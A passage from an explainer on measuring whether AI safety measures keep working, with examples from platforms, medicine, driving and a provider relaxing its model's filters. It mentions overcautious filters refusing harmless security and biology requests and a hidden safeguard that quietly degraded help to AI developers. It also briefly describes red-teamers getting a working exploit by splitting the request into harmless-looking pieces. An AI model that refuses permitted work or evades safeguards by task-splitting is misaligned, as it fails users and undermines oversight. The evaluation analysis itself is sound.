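Secrecy biases the table in the other direction, because a criminal who gets past a patch on the first day and tells nobody doesn't appear in it. To correct for both biases, a provider would have to record the date of every patch, replay the original jailbreak and search for new ones at fixed intervals, and publish the results whether or not the patch survived.

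## How users and operators change after a safety measure

A safety gain can also fade when people who are not trying to defeat a safeguard come to rely on it. Suppose a company's staff check an AI system's answers before customers see them. They catch 70% of the dangerous mistakes, so 30% get through. The company then adds a filter that catches 60% of these mistakes first. If the staff still catch 70% of the rest, only 12% of all dangerous mistakes get through. But if they rely on the filter and catch only 20% of the rest, 32% get through, slightly more than without the filter.

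The filter works equally well in both cases, so testing the filter alone would not show the difference. People can also increase a gain. If the staff learned which mistakes the filter tends to miss and caught 85% of them, only 6% would get through.

### Novelty, habituation and loss of skill

A *novelty effect* is a temporary response to something because it is new. Users may read a chatbot's safety warning carefully in the first week and then stop noticing it. *Habituation* is the change in people's behaviour as they keep using a system. It can reduce a safety gain, as when doctors start ignoring frequent alerts, or increase it, as when they learn which alerts to trust. *Loss of skill* means people do worse without a tool than if they had never had it.

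Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give precise versions of these ideas for tools that advise human decision-makers. At any given moment:

- The immediate effect compares people who get the tool for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had the tool all along with people who get it for the first time.
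- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool, after using it all along, with people who have never had it.

The total effect of having the tool all along, compared with never having it, is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. In the example, the filter immediately cuts the share of mistakes that get through from 30% to 12%, a drop of 18 percentage points. Habituation then raises the share by 20 points, to 32%, so the total effect is a rise of two points. If the filter broke down and the staff still caught only 20% of mistakes, 80% would get through instead of the original 30%, a skilling effect of 50 points.

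A short trial mostly measures the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

### What long platform experiments found

Online platforms have studied this problem more than AI companies have, because they want to know how a change will affect their business a year later but usually test it for three days to three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it had found no experiment in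 which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive money-making in games, and content quality. Content quality is the closest of these to safety. Facebook gave a random group of users fewer quality filters, and the filters against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

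| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer quality filters | More activity after 1 month (about 0.4% more posts and ads seen) | Less activity after 2 years |
| Facebook: only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after 1 year |
| YouTube: lower ranking for "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after 3 weeks | More watch time after 3 months |
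| Pinterest: notification badges | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more daily users |
| Pandora: number of adverts | Effect measured at 2 months | Effect sometimes more than twice as large after 1 year |

The Netflix figure is less reassuring than it looks because it measures whether the decision matched, not the size of the effect. A change like Pinterest's, which lost almost two-thirds of its effect, would probably still count as a match. The comparison also ends at two months, so it can't detect a reversal that takes two years.

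Effects on how often people return to a platform take especially long to settle. Participants said that on social media, a change in ranking may take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, a two-week test would show only 29% of the long-run effect.

Novelty effects are common too, though the experts disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data. The workshop's conclusions are partly expert opinion, since the organisers drafted them in advance and the participants revised them. But the participants had access to unpublished results, and they thought published work exaggerates reversals because reversals make interesting papers.

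### From engagement to harm

The platforms measured how much people used a service, not how much it harmed them. Facebook users with fewer filters probably saw more clickbait throughout the experiment. If so, the filters protected other users the whole time, even though the filters' effect on activity changed direction. The experiment therefore shows that people can take up to two years to react fully to worse content, but not that a safety gain reverses after two years.

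Harm is also much rarer than clicking or watching. A platform with millions of users can detect a 0.4% change in activity within a month, while an AI company may have only a handful of serious incidents to count. Hardly any Netflix users were trying to defeat the change being tested, so the 95% figure isn't evidence of how attackers behave.

Two findings probably carry over. The size of an effect on ordinary users can change a lot after the first month, even if its direction stays the same. Early business figures can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. A company that judged Facebook's quality filters by one month of activity would have concluded that the filters were driving people away, and might have removed them.

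### Doctors after three months with AI

Doctors use AI during colonoscopies to mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happened to this rate on days when the AI was off (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

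Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random from day to day. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, did both sets. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

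After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI switched on, which was 2.9 points higher than without it but 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had AI. Although both differences are small enough to be chance, they illustrate how comparing only examinations after the introduction can overstate a safety gain if the tool also worsens doctors' performance without it.

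The main criticism of the study is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that heavier workloads could have tired the doctors or left them less time. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

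The drop in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They told The Hospitalist that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". But the suspension of screening also affected every centre. The study is good evidence that detection fell, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison with similar centres that never used AI. It also found no fall in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although it was too small to rule one out.

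Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The difference matters because a doctor might correct a habit within days, while a lost skill could require retraining. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show which had happened, or whether the rate recovered.

### Drivers after a month of partial automation

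Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

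A later month-long study of Pilot Assist found a less regular pattern. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Some became more distracted over the month, but others were distracted from the beginning, and one of the three groups did about as many other tasks in the first two weeks as in the last two. The groups had different versions of the software, and the researchers couldn't say whether that explained the differences.

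Habituation is only part of the problem. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) found that drivers' average glance at the touchscreen was 0.45 seconds longer with automated steering and speed control than in manual driving, and glances of more than two seconds were 263% more likely. Because these figures don't measure change over time, they can't show how much of the difference was there on the first day.

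A second IIHS study looked directly at a safety measure, Tesla Autopilot's reminders to pay attention when it doesn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel. For a month, the researchers followed 14 people who had never used such a system. According to EVMagz's *Study Reveals Increased Driver Distraction in Vehicles with Partial Automation*, the cars gave 3,858 warnings over more than 12,000 miles, about one every three miles, and most drivers responded within three seconds.

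Many drivers had learned how often the reminders came and how to stop them, so a manufacturer should not take those quick responses as proof that the reminders worked. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's announcement that if people learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. The measure of success can therefore improve while drivers pay less attention to the road.

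These studies are better evidence of changed behaviour than of harm, because they measured attention, not crashes. Each lasted about a month, so they can't show whether drivers' attention kept falling, levelled off or recovered after a frightening moment.

### A cautious chatbot in a hospital

The effects of a single safeguard can also fade at different speeds. In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) gave randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines but readily recommended diagnostic tests. The researchers attribute this difference to safeguards that AI companies use to avoid legal liability.

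Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. In the months after the experiment, the fall in prescriptions faded, but the same patients were still 1.6 points more likely to have tests. If fewer prescriptions were a benefit and extra tests a drawback, about 60% of the drawback remained after the benefit had disappeared.

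Chen and colleagues call the evidence on lasting effects suggestive, and don't claim that fewer prescriptions made patients better off. The patients had lost access to the study's chatbot by then, so the result shows what remained after the experiment, not how the effect would have changed with continued use. The doctors' habits didn't change, but only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, which may have been too few to influence their doctors.

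### Why operators loosen safeguards

Operators usually loosen a safeguard deliberately, often for a good reason, whereas drivers and doctors may change their behavior without meaning to. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless requests, but they don't see the attacks it prevents. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in food delivery, where the cost of having enough couriers is immediately obvious, but the benefit of fewer late meals is slow to appear and hard to measure.

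Anthropic, for example, is both provider and operator of Fable 5, so it decides how strict the model's filters are. At the launch in June 2026, the company's Dianne Penn said it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to send fewer harmless requests to a weaker model over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Users began complaining immediately. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that Fable 5 refused to read any blog post related to hacking. Another security specialist said that asking for secure code triggered the filters.

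Anthropic changed one safeguard within days. The safeguard had made the model less helpful to people developing advanced AI models, without their knowledge. After an outcry, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Willison noted that the restriction remained. But determined users who can see a refusal know when to try a different wording, so the change may still have made the safeguard somewhat less effective.

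### How Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because it feared that someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon. It chose this very broad filter rather than delay the release until it had a more precise one. On 7 August it narrowed the filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results then usually got an answer, but professional research in fields such as virology remained blocked.

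On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser filters against hacking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) links the changes to customers' complaints. The founder of a company that sends requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

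The fall in interventions doesn't show whether any safety was lost. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests a month, ten of them dangerous. If the company relaxes the filter so that it blocks only 1,500, the number of blocked requests falls by 85% whether those 1,500 include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the revised filters still caught all the harmful examples in the company's hacking test, and that the model resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. One outside firm spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak and couldn't get a complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, the firm got one with the help of a weaker model, by splitting the work into pieces that mostly looked harmless.

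These results make a large loss of protection against hacking unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. A score of 100% on a test doesn't show how close the filter came to failing. Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 25 hours. The August announcement says only that the biology filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, and gives no figure.

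Part of the change came from Anthropic's decision to permit much of what its patch against the Amazon technique had blocked. Two months after the patch, the company allowed anyone to use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code, though not to write programs that exploit them or to search compiled programs, for which the source code may be unavailable. Attackers therefore didn't have to get round the patch for the uses that were now permitted.

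Anthropic has a reasonable argument for allowing searches for software flaws. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and Anthropic had already said in July that it didn't want to block searches that other widely available models could do just as well. But the decision makes the figures before and after it hard to compare. The company describes the 60% as a fall in false positives as well as interventions, and says it came partly from allowing these searches. A request that the filter was right to block in August could therefore be a false positive in September. The July gain would be largely gone if reports of software flaws counted as failures, but it might have survived if only working exploits did.

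### Instructions, further training and human review

Operators can also weaken a safeguard by changing the model's standing instructions. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests in seven languages, once with no standing instructions and once with those it uses on claude.ai. It left out the separate filters that also protect the public versions. The table shows how often the models helped with the harmful requests.

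| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Instructions used on claude.ai | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about eleven times as often without instructions as with them. Its rate of harmful answers was the same as Fable 5's on claude.ai, but about three-quarters higher for an operator that supplied no instructions. A provider could therefore truthfully say that safety had held steady in its own product, even though it had declined in a customer's.

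The practical difference is probably smaller, because Anthropic grades these answers strictly and most operators write some instructions of their own. Many of the answers Anthropic counted as harmful advised against drug use but included too much detail. Still, an operator that replaced careful instructions with shorter ones might lose part of the protection without noticing, because the model would still answer ordinary customers normally.

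Further training, or *fine-tuning*, carries a similar risk. An operator that trains a model on its own examples changes the same internal settings that make the model refuse dangerous requests, so it may weaken those refusals by accident. There is little public evidence about how often this happens in real products, or how long after a safety improvement. Operators have little reason to publish such evidence, and the provider may not know what each operator has changed.

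There is similarly little direct evidence about businesses that cut human review after a few quiet months. The studies of doctors and drivers suggest that people may check less carefully even if their employer changes nothing. In the example of the filter and the staff, the staff must catch at least 25% of the mistakes that reach them for the company to do no worse than before. A company could test this by regularly mixing known mistakes in with the real answers and counting how many the staff catch. That would reveal a decline in checking within weeks, before customers had suffered enough harm to show up in the incident figures.

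## What a before-after comparison can show

The simplest way to judge a safety change from incident figures is to compare the rates before and after it. If a chatbot gave 50 dangerous answers per 100,000 relevant conversations in March, was updated in April, and gave 30 per 100,000 in May, this *before-after comparison* puts the safety gain at 40%. It doesn't require a group of users without the change, so a provider can use it even when a change reaches every user on the same day.

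The 40% is correct only if the rate would have stayed at 50 without the update. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the rate might have changed anyway for several reasons.

### Why the rate might have changed anyway

A chatbot's rate of dangerous answers may already have been falling before an update. Suppose it fell by two each month for six months, from 40 to 30, averaging 35. After the update it stays at 28 for six months, 20% below the earlier average. But if the decline had continued, the rate would have averaged 23 over those months, so the update may have made the chatbot about 22% worse. Wilder and Zhou (2025) warn in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that an existing trend can reverse the apparent result of an AI deployment in this way.

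Seasons cause similar errors. If students have more conversations about stress during exams, a fix launched as exams end in June will look effective in July whether or not it worked.

A change in the mix of users can also lower the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot responds badly in 5% of relevant conversations with teenagers and 1% of those with adults. If teenagers' share of these conversations falls from 30% to 10%, the overall failure rate falls from 2.2% to 1.4%, a drop of 36%, although the chatbot is no safer for anyone. A provider can avoid mistaking this for a safety gain by comparing each group separately, but only if it knows which group each user belongs to.

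The count also depends on what people report and how the company defines an incident. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) describes a national evaluation of British cameras that left out South Wales's figures for deaths and serious injuries because a change of definition might have affected them. AI companies also redefine their categories, as Anthropic did when it began to allow searches for software flaws that its filters had blocked.

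### An upgrade that cut errors by three-quarters

Companies often release several changes at once, and a before-after comparison measures their combined effect. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Labs experiment from September 2026 that shows how misleading this can be. The researchers studied a tool that turns written requests into app and website designs. They randomly gave some users a version with an extra planning step, in which the tool considered several visual styles before writing any code. An equally large group kept the ordinary version.

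Partway through the 54-day experiment, Google replaced the models behind the tool for both groups. Among users without the planning step, the rate of server exceptions (errors on Google's computers) fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, a drop of 75%. Their thumbs-down ratings fell by 37%.

The planning step raised the rate of server exceptions, by 15.6% after the upgrade. If Google had instead given the step to everyone on the day of the upgrade, the error rate would have fallen from 1.303% to about 0.38%. Anyone comparing those two figures could have credited the step with a 71% improvement.

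Zhang and colleagues point out that traffic and season changed over the same weeks, so even the upgrade may not account for all of the fall in server errors. Server errors are not safety failures, but a new model can change the rate of harmful answers just as abruptly.

### A fix launched after a bad month

Companies often act when something has just gone wrong, which can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a chatbot causes an average of 10 incidents a month. One month it causes 18 by chance, and the company launches a fix that does nothing. The next month it causes 10 again, and the company reports a 44% reduction in incidents (8 divided by 18).

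An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If incidents occur independently at a steady average of ten a month, about one month in 70 will have 18 or more. A company that tracks 20 kinds of incident, each with this average, will see at least one of them reach 18 in about a quarter of all months. If it launches a fix each time, most of the fixes will appear to work even if none has any effect.

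A longer baseline reduces the error. If the company had used the whole previous year, with 11 months at 10 and one at 18, the apparent improvement would have been only 6%. But a bad month may bring press coverage, which prompts more people to report incidents. Reports then fall when the coverage stops, whether or not the fix works.

### How large the error was for speed cameras

Road safety researchers have measured this error, because British authorities often put speed cameras where there had recently been many collisions. In *The Evaluation of Mobile Road Safety Cameras in North Yorkshire*, Thorpe and Fawcett (2017) report that casualties at the camera sites fell from 46 to 33. They estimate that regression to the mean accounts for about 4.5 of this drop of 13, the general trend for 0.5, and the cameras for the remaining eight.

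The error was larger at the 56 Northumbria sites studied in Fawcett and Thorpe's *Mobile safety cameras* (2013). Casualties there fell by 32%, but the cameras accounted for a fall of only 7%, according to the York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025). Maher's *Statistical Advice* (2013) attributes 34 percentage points of the national evaluation's 54% fall in fatal and serious collisions to regression to the mean, ten to the trend and ten to the cameras.

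| Sites | What researchers counted | Fall after the cameras arrived | Fall due to the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Yorkshire, 22 sites | Casualties | 28% | 20% |
| Northumbria, 56 sites | Casualties | 32% | 7% |
| Britain, 79 sites with 30 mph limits | Fatal and serious accidents | 24% | 11% |
| National evaluation, 216 urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 54% | 10% |

The 79 sites come from *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2005). For all injury accidents at these sites, the before-after comparison slightly understated the cameras' effect instead. Accidents fell by 20%, but the cameras' estimated effect was a 22% reduction, because the national trend was upward over the periods compared. Since the error can go in either direction, a reader can't correct a before-after figure by subtracting a standard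 amount.

To estimate the error, researchers usually combine a site's own record with the record of similar sites:

m = αμ + (1 − α)x, where α = 1/(1 + μ/K)

Here x is the number of collisions at the site before the camera, μ is the number a statistical model predicts for similar sites, and m is the corrected baseline. K measures how precise the model is, and a larger K gives more weight to its prediction.

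In Maher's example, a site had eight collisions in the three years before a camera was installed, while the model predicts 6.12. With K at 1.92, the model's prediction gets a weight α of 0.24, and the corrected baseline is 7.55. After adjusting for the national decline in accidents, Maher would expect 16.5 collisions in the eight years after installation if the camera had no effect. There were ten, a reduction of 39.5%. A plain comparison of yearly rates would have given 53%, and most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the national trend.

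Choosing the similar sites is the difficult part. Allsop quotes an analyst who would make the correction if someone could supply the right mean. The model in the national evaluation used only traffic, road length and the number of junctions. Police and engineers had chosen the camera sites partly because of their history of speed-related collisions, so these roads were probably more dangerous than the model predicted. The 216 sites were also unrepresentative, because two-thirds of the fixed cameras were in one county, Staffordshire.

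Allsop therefore thinks the evaluation overstated regression to the mean and understated the benefit of cameras. That is a good reason to doubt the 10% figure, but not to go back to 54%. An AI company would face the same problem in deciding which other products or kinds of incident were similar enough to show what was normal.

A baseline measured after the decision to act avoids the need for a model. Maher cites a study of 906 road sites where at least six months passed between the decision to make a safety improvement and the work itself. After the work, accidents were 43% lower than before the decision, but only 23% lower than during the wait. An AI provider shouldn't delay a useful safeguard to get a better baseline. But if it needs several weeks to build and test a fix, the incidents in those weeks are a fairer baseline than the month that prompted the work.

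### Projecting the earlier trend

An *interrupted time series* accounts for existing trends. The analyst measures the rate at regular intervals, estimates its level and slope before the change, extends that line past the change, and measures how far the later rate departs from it. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) describes the method as arguably the "next best" approach when a randomised trial isn't possible, as long as several assumptions hold.

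Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the standard equation, which they later corrected in a *Corrigendum* (2020):

Y_t = β0 + β1T + β2X_t + β3(T − T0)X_t

The terms are:

- Y_t is the rate of harm at time t.
- T is the time since the records began, here in months, and T0 is the month of the change.
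- X_t is 0 before the change and 1 after it.
- β0 is the rate when the records began.
- β1 is the slope before the change, in other words how much the rate rose or fell each month.
- β2 is the immediate jump or drop at the change.
- β3 is the difference between the later slope and the earlier one.

The projection without the change is β0 + β1T, so the estimated effect at any later time is β2 + β3(T − T0). When the outcome is the rate of dangerous answers, a negative β2 with a positive β3 means that the initial gain is fading. Suppose a provider changes a chatbot in month 24 and finds that, per 100,000 conversations, β2 is −40 dangerous answers and β3 is +2 per month. The change prevented 40 dangerous answers at first and 30 after five months, and if this trend continues, the gain will be gone after 20 months.

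The uncorrected equation had T in place of (T − T0) in its last term. It fits the same lines, but β2 would be −88, because it would measure the gap between the lines at the start of the records, two years before the change. Anyone who read −88 as the immediate gain would overstate that gain by more than a factor of two.

A safety gain rarely fades at a constant rate, and the equation can model other patterns, such as a delayed or temporary effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the pattern before looking at the results. An analyst who tries several and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

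Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, is one example. A study of 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems estimated that admissions fell by about 11%. After adjustment for seasons and extra variation between months, the 95% confidence interval was 5% to 16%. Analysts should also check whether neighbouring months resemble each other for reasons other than season, since treating them as independent can make a result look more certain than it is.

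The ban suited a before-after comparison because it had a clear starting date and its effect on heart attacks should have been quick. But the method can't separate the effect of a change from the effects of other things that happened at the same time. Italian hospitals, for instance, had been gradually adopting a new test for heart damage since 2000, which could have altered the number of cases they recorded.

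### An AI writing tool on Change.org

The petition website Change.org began testing an AI petition-drafting tool on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada in April 2023 and launched it fully there in October. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions to find out what difference the tool made.

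The interrupted time series used the start of testing as the date of the change. The number of users who had the tool during the test was unknown, so the analysis tested for a change in slope. Petitions in the three countries with the tool began to get longer and more complex at a faster rate, while those in countries without it did not. That is good evidence that the tool changed how people wrote.

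After testing began, the share of petitions that got ten signatures, or a comment within 30 days, also appeared to rise faster in the three countries with the tool. The same thing happened in the countries without it, so something else was probably responsible. Someone who looked only at the three countries might have concluded that the tool helped. The team's main analysis, which used Australia's later launch date as a comparison, found no improvement.

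Corpus and colleagues also checked whether the tool had attracted different users. They estimated how many people would have written petitions without it, using earlier trends, seasonal patterns and figures from other countries. The actual number was 354 below the estimate, with a 95% credible interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above. This shows no sign of an influx, though the same number of users could still include different people.

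Among people who got the tool between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions that received a comment fell from 40.5% for the first to 35.7% for the second. The same people are compared both times, so a change in the mix of users can't explain the fall, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the tool caused it.

But second petitions did worse in every group. The odds of a comment fell by 25% among people who gained the tool between petitions, and by 34% among those who had it both times. Corpus and colleagues attribute the general decline to regression to the mean, perhaps because people are more likely to write again after an unusually successful first petition. An AI provider could mistake regression to the mean for a safety gain if it gave a new safeguard to the users with the most incidents and then followed only them.

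### Why a longer window helps and hurts

The longer a provider measures after a change, the more fade it can see, but the more likely it is that something unrelated will also move the rate, such as a new model, a news story or a competitor's price cut. Suppose such events happen at random, once every four months on average:

| Months since the change | Gain lost if it halves every 2 months | Gain lost if it halves every 12 months | Chance of no unrelated event |
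|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 6% | 78% |
| 3 | 65% | 16% | 47% |
| 6 | 88% | 29% | 22% |
| 12 | 98% | 50% | 5% |

A before-after comparison can reveal a fast fade in the safety gain much more reliably than a slow one. Three months is long enough to see most of the loss if the gain fades quickly, with almost an even chance that nothing else has interfered. A slowly fading gain takes a year to shrink by half, and by then something else has almost certainly interfered.

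Events may occur more often than once every four months. Anthropic changed the filters on its Fable models three times between 1 July and 1 September 2026. Some of these changes might not affect a particular harm, but an analyst would have to show that.

The projection also becomes less reliable with time. If the true slope differs from the estimate by one incident a month, the projection is off by three incidents after three months and by 12 after a year. If the earlier rate was falling, a straight line can predict a negative number of incidents.

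More data from before the change would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that older data can mislead if the trend has since changed. For an AI product, two years of history may cover several models, and the early months may be weak evidence of how the latest one would have behaved without the change.

### When the comparison is good enough

A before-after comparison can be convincing when the effect is large and immediate, the earlier rate was stable, and the company measured harm the same way throughout. On the A61 Leeds Road in North Yorkshire, casualties fell from 33 in the five years before a mobile camera to seven in the five years after. Correcting for regression to the mean and trend reduced that fall of 26 by only about 1.4. Chance and a gentle trend can't easily produce a fall that large in five years of records.

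For an AI system, a before-after comparison would work well if a provider switched on a filter on a known day, changed nothing else, and had months of earlier data in which harmful answers stayed between 80 and 120 a week. If the number drops to 20 that week and stays there for a month, the filter is by far the most likely explanation. If it drops to 95, the provider has learned very little. Even a large fall is hard to interpret when the provider releases a new model on the same day, as the Google experiment shows.

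The 65% to 80% fall in poor responses that OpenAI reported is probably too large to be an ordinary seasonal change. It is reasonable evidence that the October version of ChatGPT initially behaved better than the August version, but it doesn't show which part of the update caused the improvement.

Keeping the measurement fixed may be the hardest condition to meet, because companies often use AI models to grade conversations and may want to replace those models too. A provider that changes its grader can have the new one score a sample of old conversations, so that both periods have scores from the same grader. Wilder and Zhou also recommend that researchers publish the trend before the change and any shift in who was using the system, so that readers can judge other explanations.

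Another check is whether the harm returns when the safeguard stops working. A provider shouldn't switch off a useful safeguard to test this, but safeguards sometimes fail by accident. Allsop reports that drivers went faster at various sites where they could see that the speed camera was out of action. If harmful answers increase when a filter fails and decrease when it is restored, a trend or seasonal effect is a much less plausible explanation. A failure a year after launch would also show whether the filter was still preventing harm.

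## What a staggered rollout can show

Giving a safety fix to some users before others lets a provider separate its effect from that of a news story that breaks in the same week. A before-after comparison can't do this, because the news could also have affected everyone who got the fix. Suppose a filter alone would cut harmful answers from 20 to 10 per 100,000 conversations, but the news story adds five. The rate falls from 20 to 15 among users with the filter and rises from 20 to 25 among users still waiting for it. A before-after comparison would put the gain at five. The correct figure is ten, the difference between the two groups' changes.

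Statisticians call this a *difference in differences*. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the filter, an assumption called *parallel trends*. If a provider gave the filter to businesses first and to students later, an exam season could break the assumption. Assigning users to the groups at random avoids such systematic differences, and chance differences are small when each group has many users.

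### Who gets the change, and when

In a *staggered rollout*, a change reaches different groups on different dates, and the later groups serve as the comparison until they receive it. Many companies already release changes this way. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) describes releases that slowly increase the share of users who receive a change, so that an unexpected side effect harms fewer people. A provider that does this can get a fair comparison simply by randomizing the order in which groups receive the change.

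A *stepped-wedge trial* is a staggered rollout with a fixed timetable. All groups start without the change and end with it, and researchers randomly assign when each one switches. They measure every group in every period. In medicine, the groups are often hospitals or wards. An AI provider could use whole businesses, since colleagues share habits and workarounds, but ten businesses are still a small sample even if they produce a million conversations.

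A *holdback* is a group that goes without the change for a long period while others have it. Sigerson and colleagues call long-term holdbacks the gold standard for measuring long-term effects because they preserve the comparison throughout. The Google Labs experiment had a holdback, so the researchers could still measure the effect of the planning step after a new model changed everyone's error rate.

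### How a fading gain can look larger

Suppose a provider gives a filter to group A in month 2 and to group B in month 3. Without the filter, each group would have 20 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations every month. The filter prevents 10 of these in a group's first month of using it but only 2 in the second, because attackers find a way around it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
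| Group A | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Group B | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The true effects are −10 and −2 in group A and −10 in group B, an average of −7.3. The usual way to estimate the effect is to fit this equation:

Y_gt = α_g + μ_t + βD_gt

Y_gt is the rate in group g in month t, α_g is the group's usual level, and μ_t is whatever affects both groups that month. D_gt is 1 if the group has the filter that month and 0 if it doesn't. β is the filter's effect, assumed to be the same every month.

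For these figures, β is −14, so the provider would report that the filter prevents 14 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, although it never prevented more than 10.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that this kind of regression is a weighted average of simpler comparisons between two groups over two periods. There are two such comparisons here, with equal weight:

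- Between months 1 and 2, group A gets the filter while B goes without. A falls by 10 and B doesn't change, so the estimate is −10, which is correct.
- Between months 2 and 3, group B gets the filter while A already has it. B falls by 10 and A rises by 8, so the estimate is −10 − 8 = −18.

The average is −14. The second comparison uses group A to represent what would have happened to B without the filter. A's rate rose because its filter was failing, but the calculation treats that rise as a general trend that B avoided. The more the gain fades in A, the better the filter appears to work in B.

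A growing gain causes the opposite error. If the filter had prevented two harmful answers in a group's first month and ten in its second, β would be +2, and a useful filter would look harmful. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that the estimate is a weighted sum of the true effects at each time since the change. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative, so the estimate can have the wrong sign.

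In the example, the weights are 1.5 for the first month and −0.5 for the second:

1.5 × (−10) − 0.5 × (−2) = −14

Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, prove that any three-period trial of this kind has the same weights, whatever the relative sizes of the groups. They also show that in longer trials with evenly spaced starts, if the effect follows a straight line over time, the regression's β is the value on that line half a period after the change. In the example, the effect weakens by eight between the first month and the second, so going back half a month from −10 gives −14. Running the trial for longer doesn't bring the estimate closer to the long-run effect.

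The error can be just as serious when the gain fades along a curve, as in the earlier example of a change that cuts harm by 80% at first and loses half its effect every two months. Halkiewicz and Alexeev reanalysed a seven-period hospital trial and calculated its weights, which run from 0.744 for the first period after the change to −0.118 for the sixth. With those weights applied to monthly periods in the example, the regression would give an estimate of 69%. The true average over the six months is 34%, and even the first month's average is only 68%.

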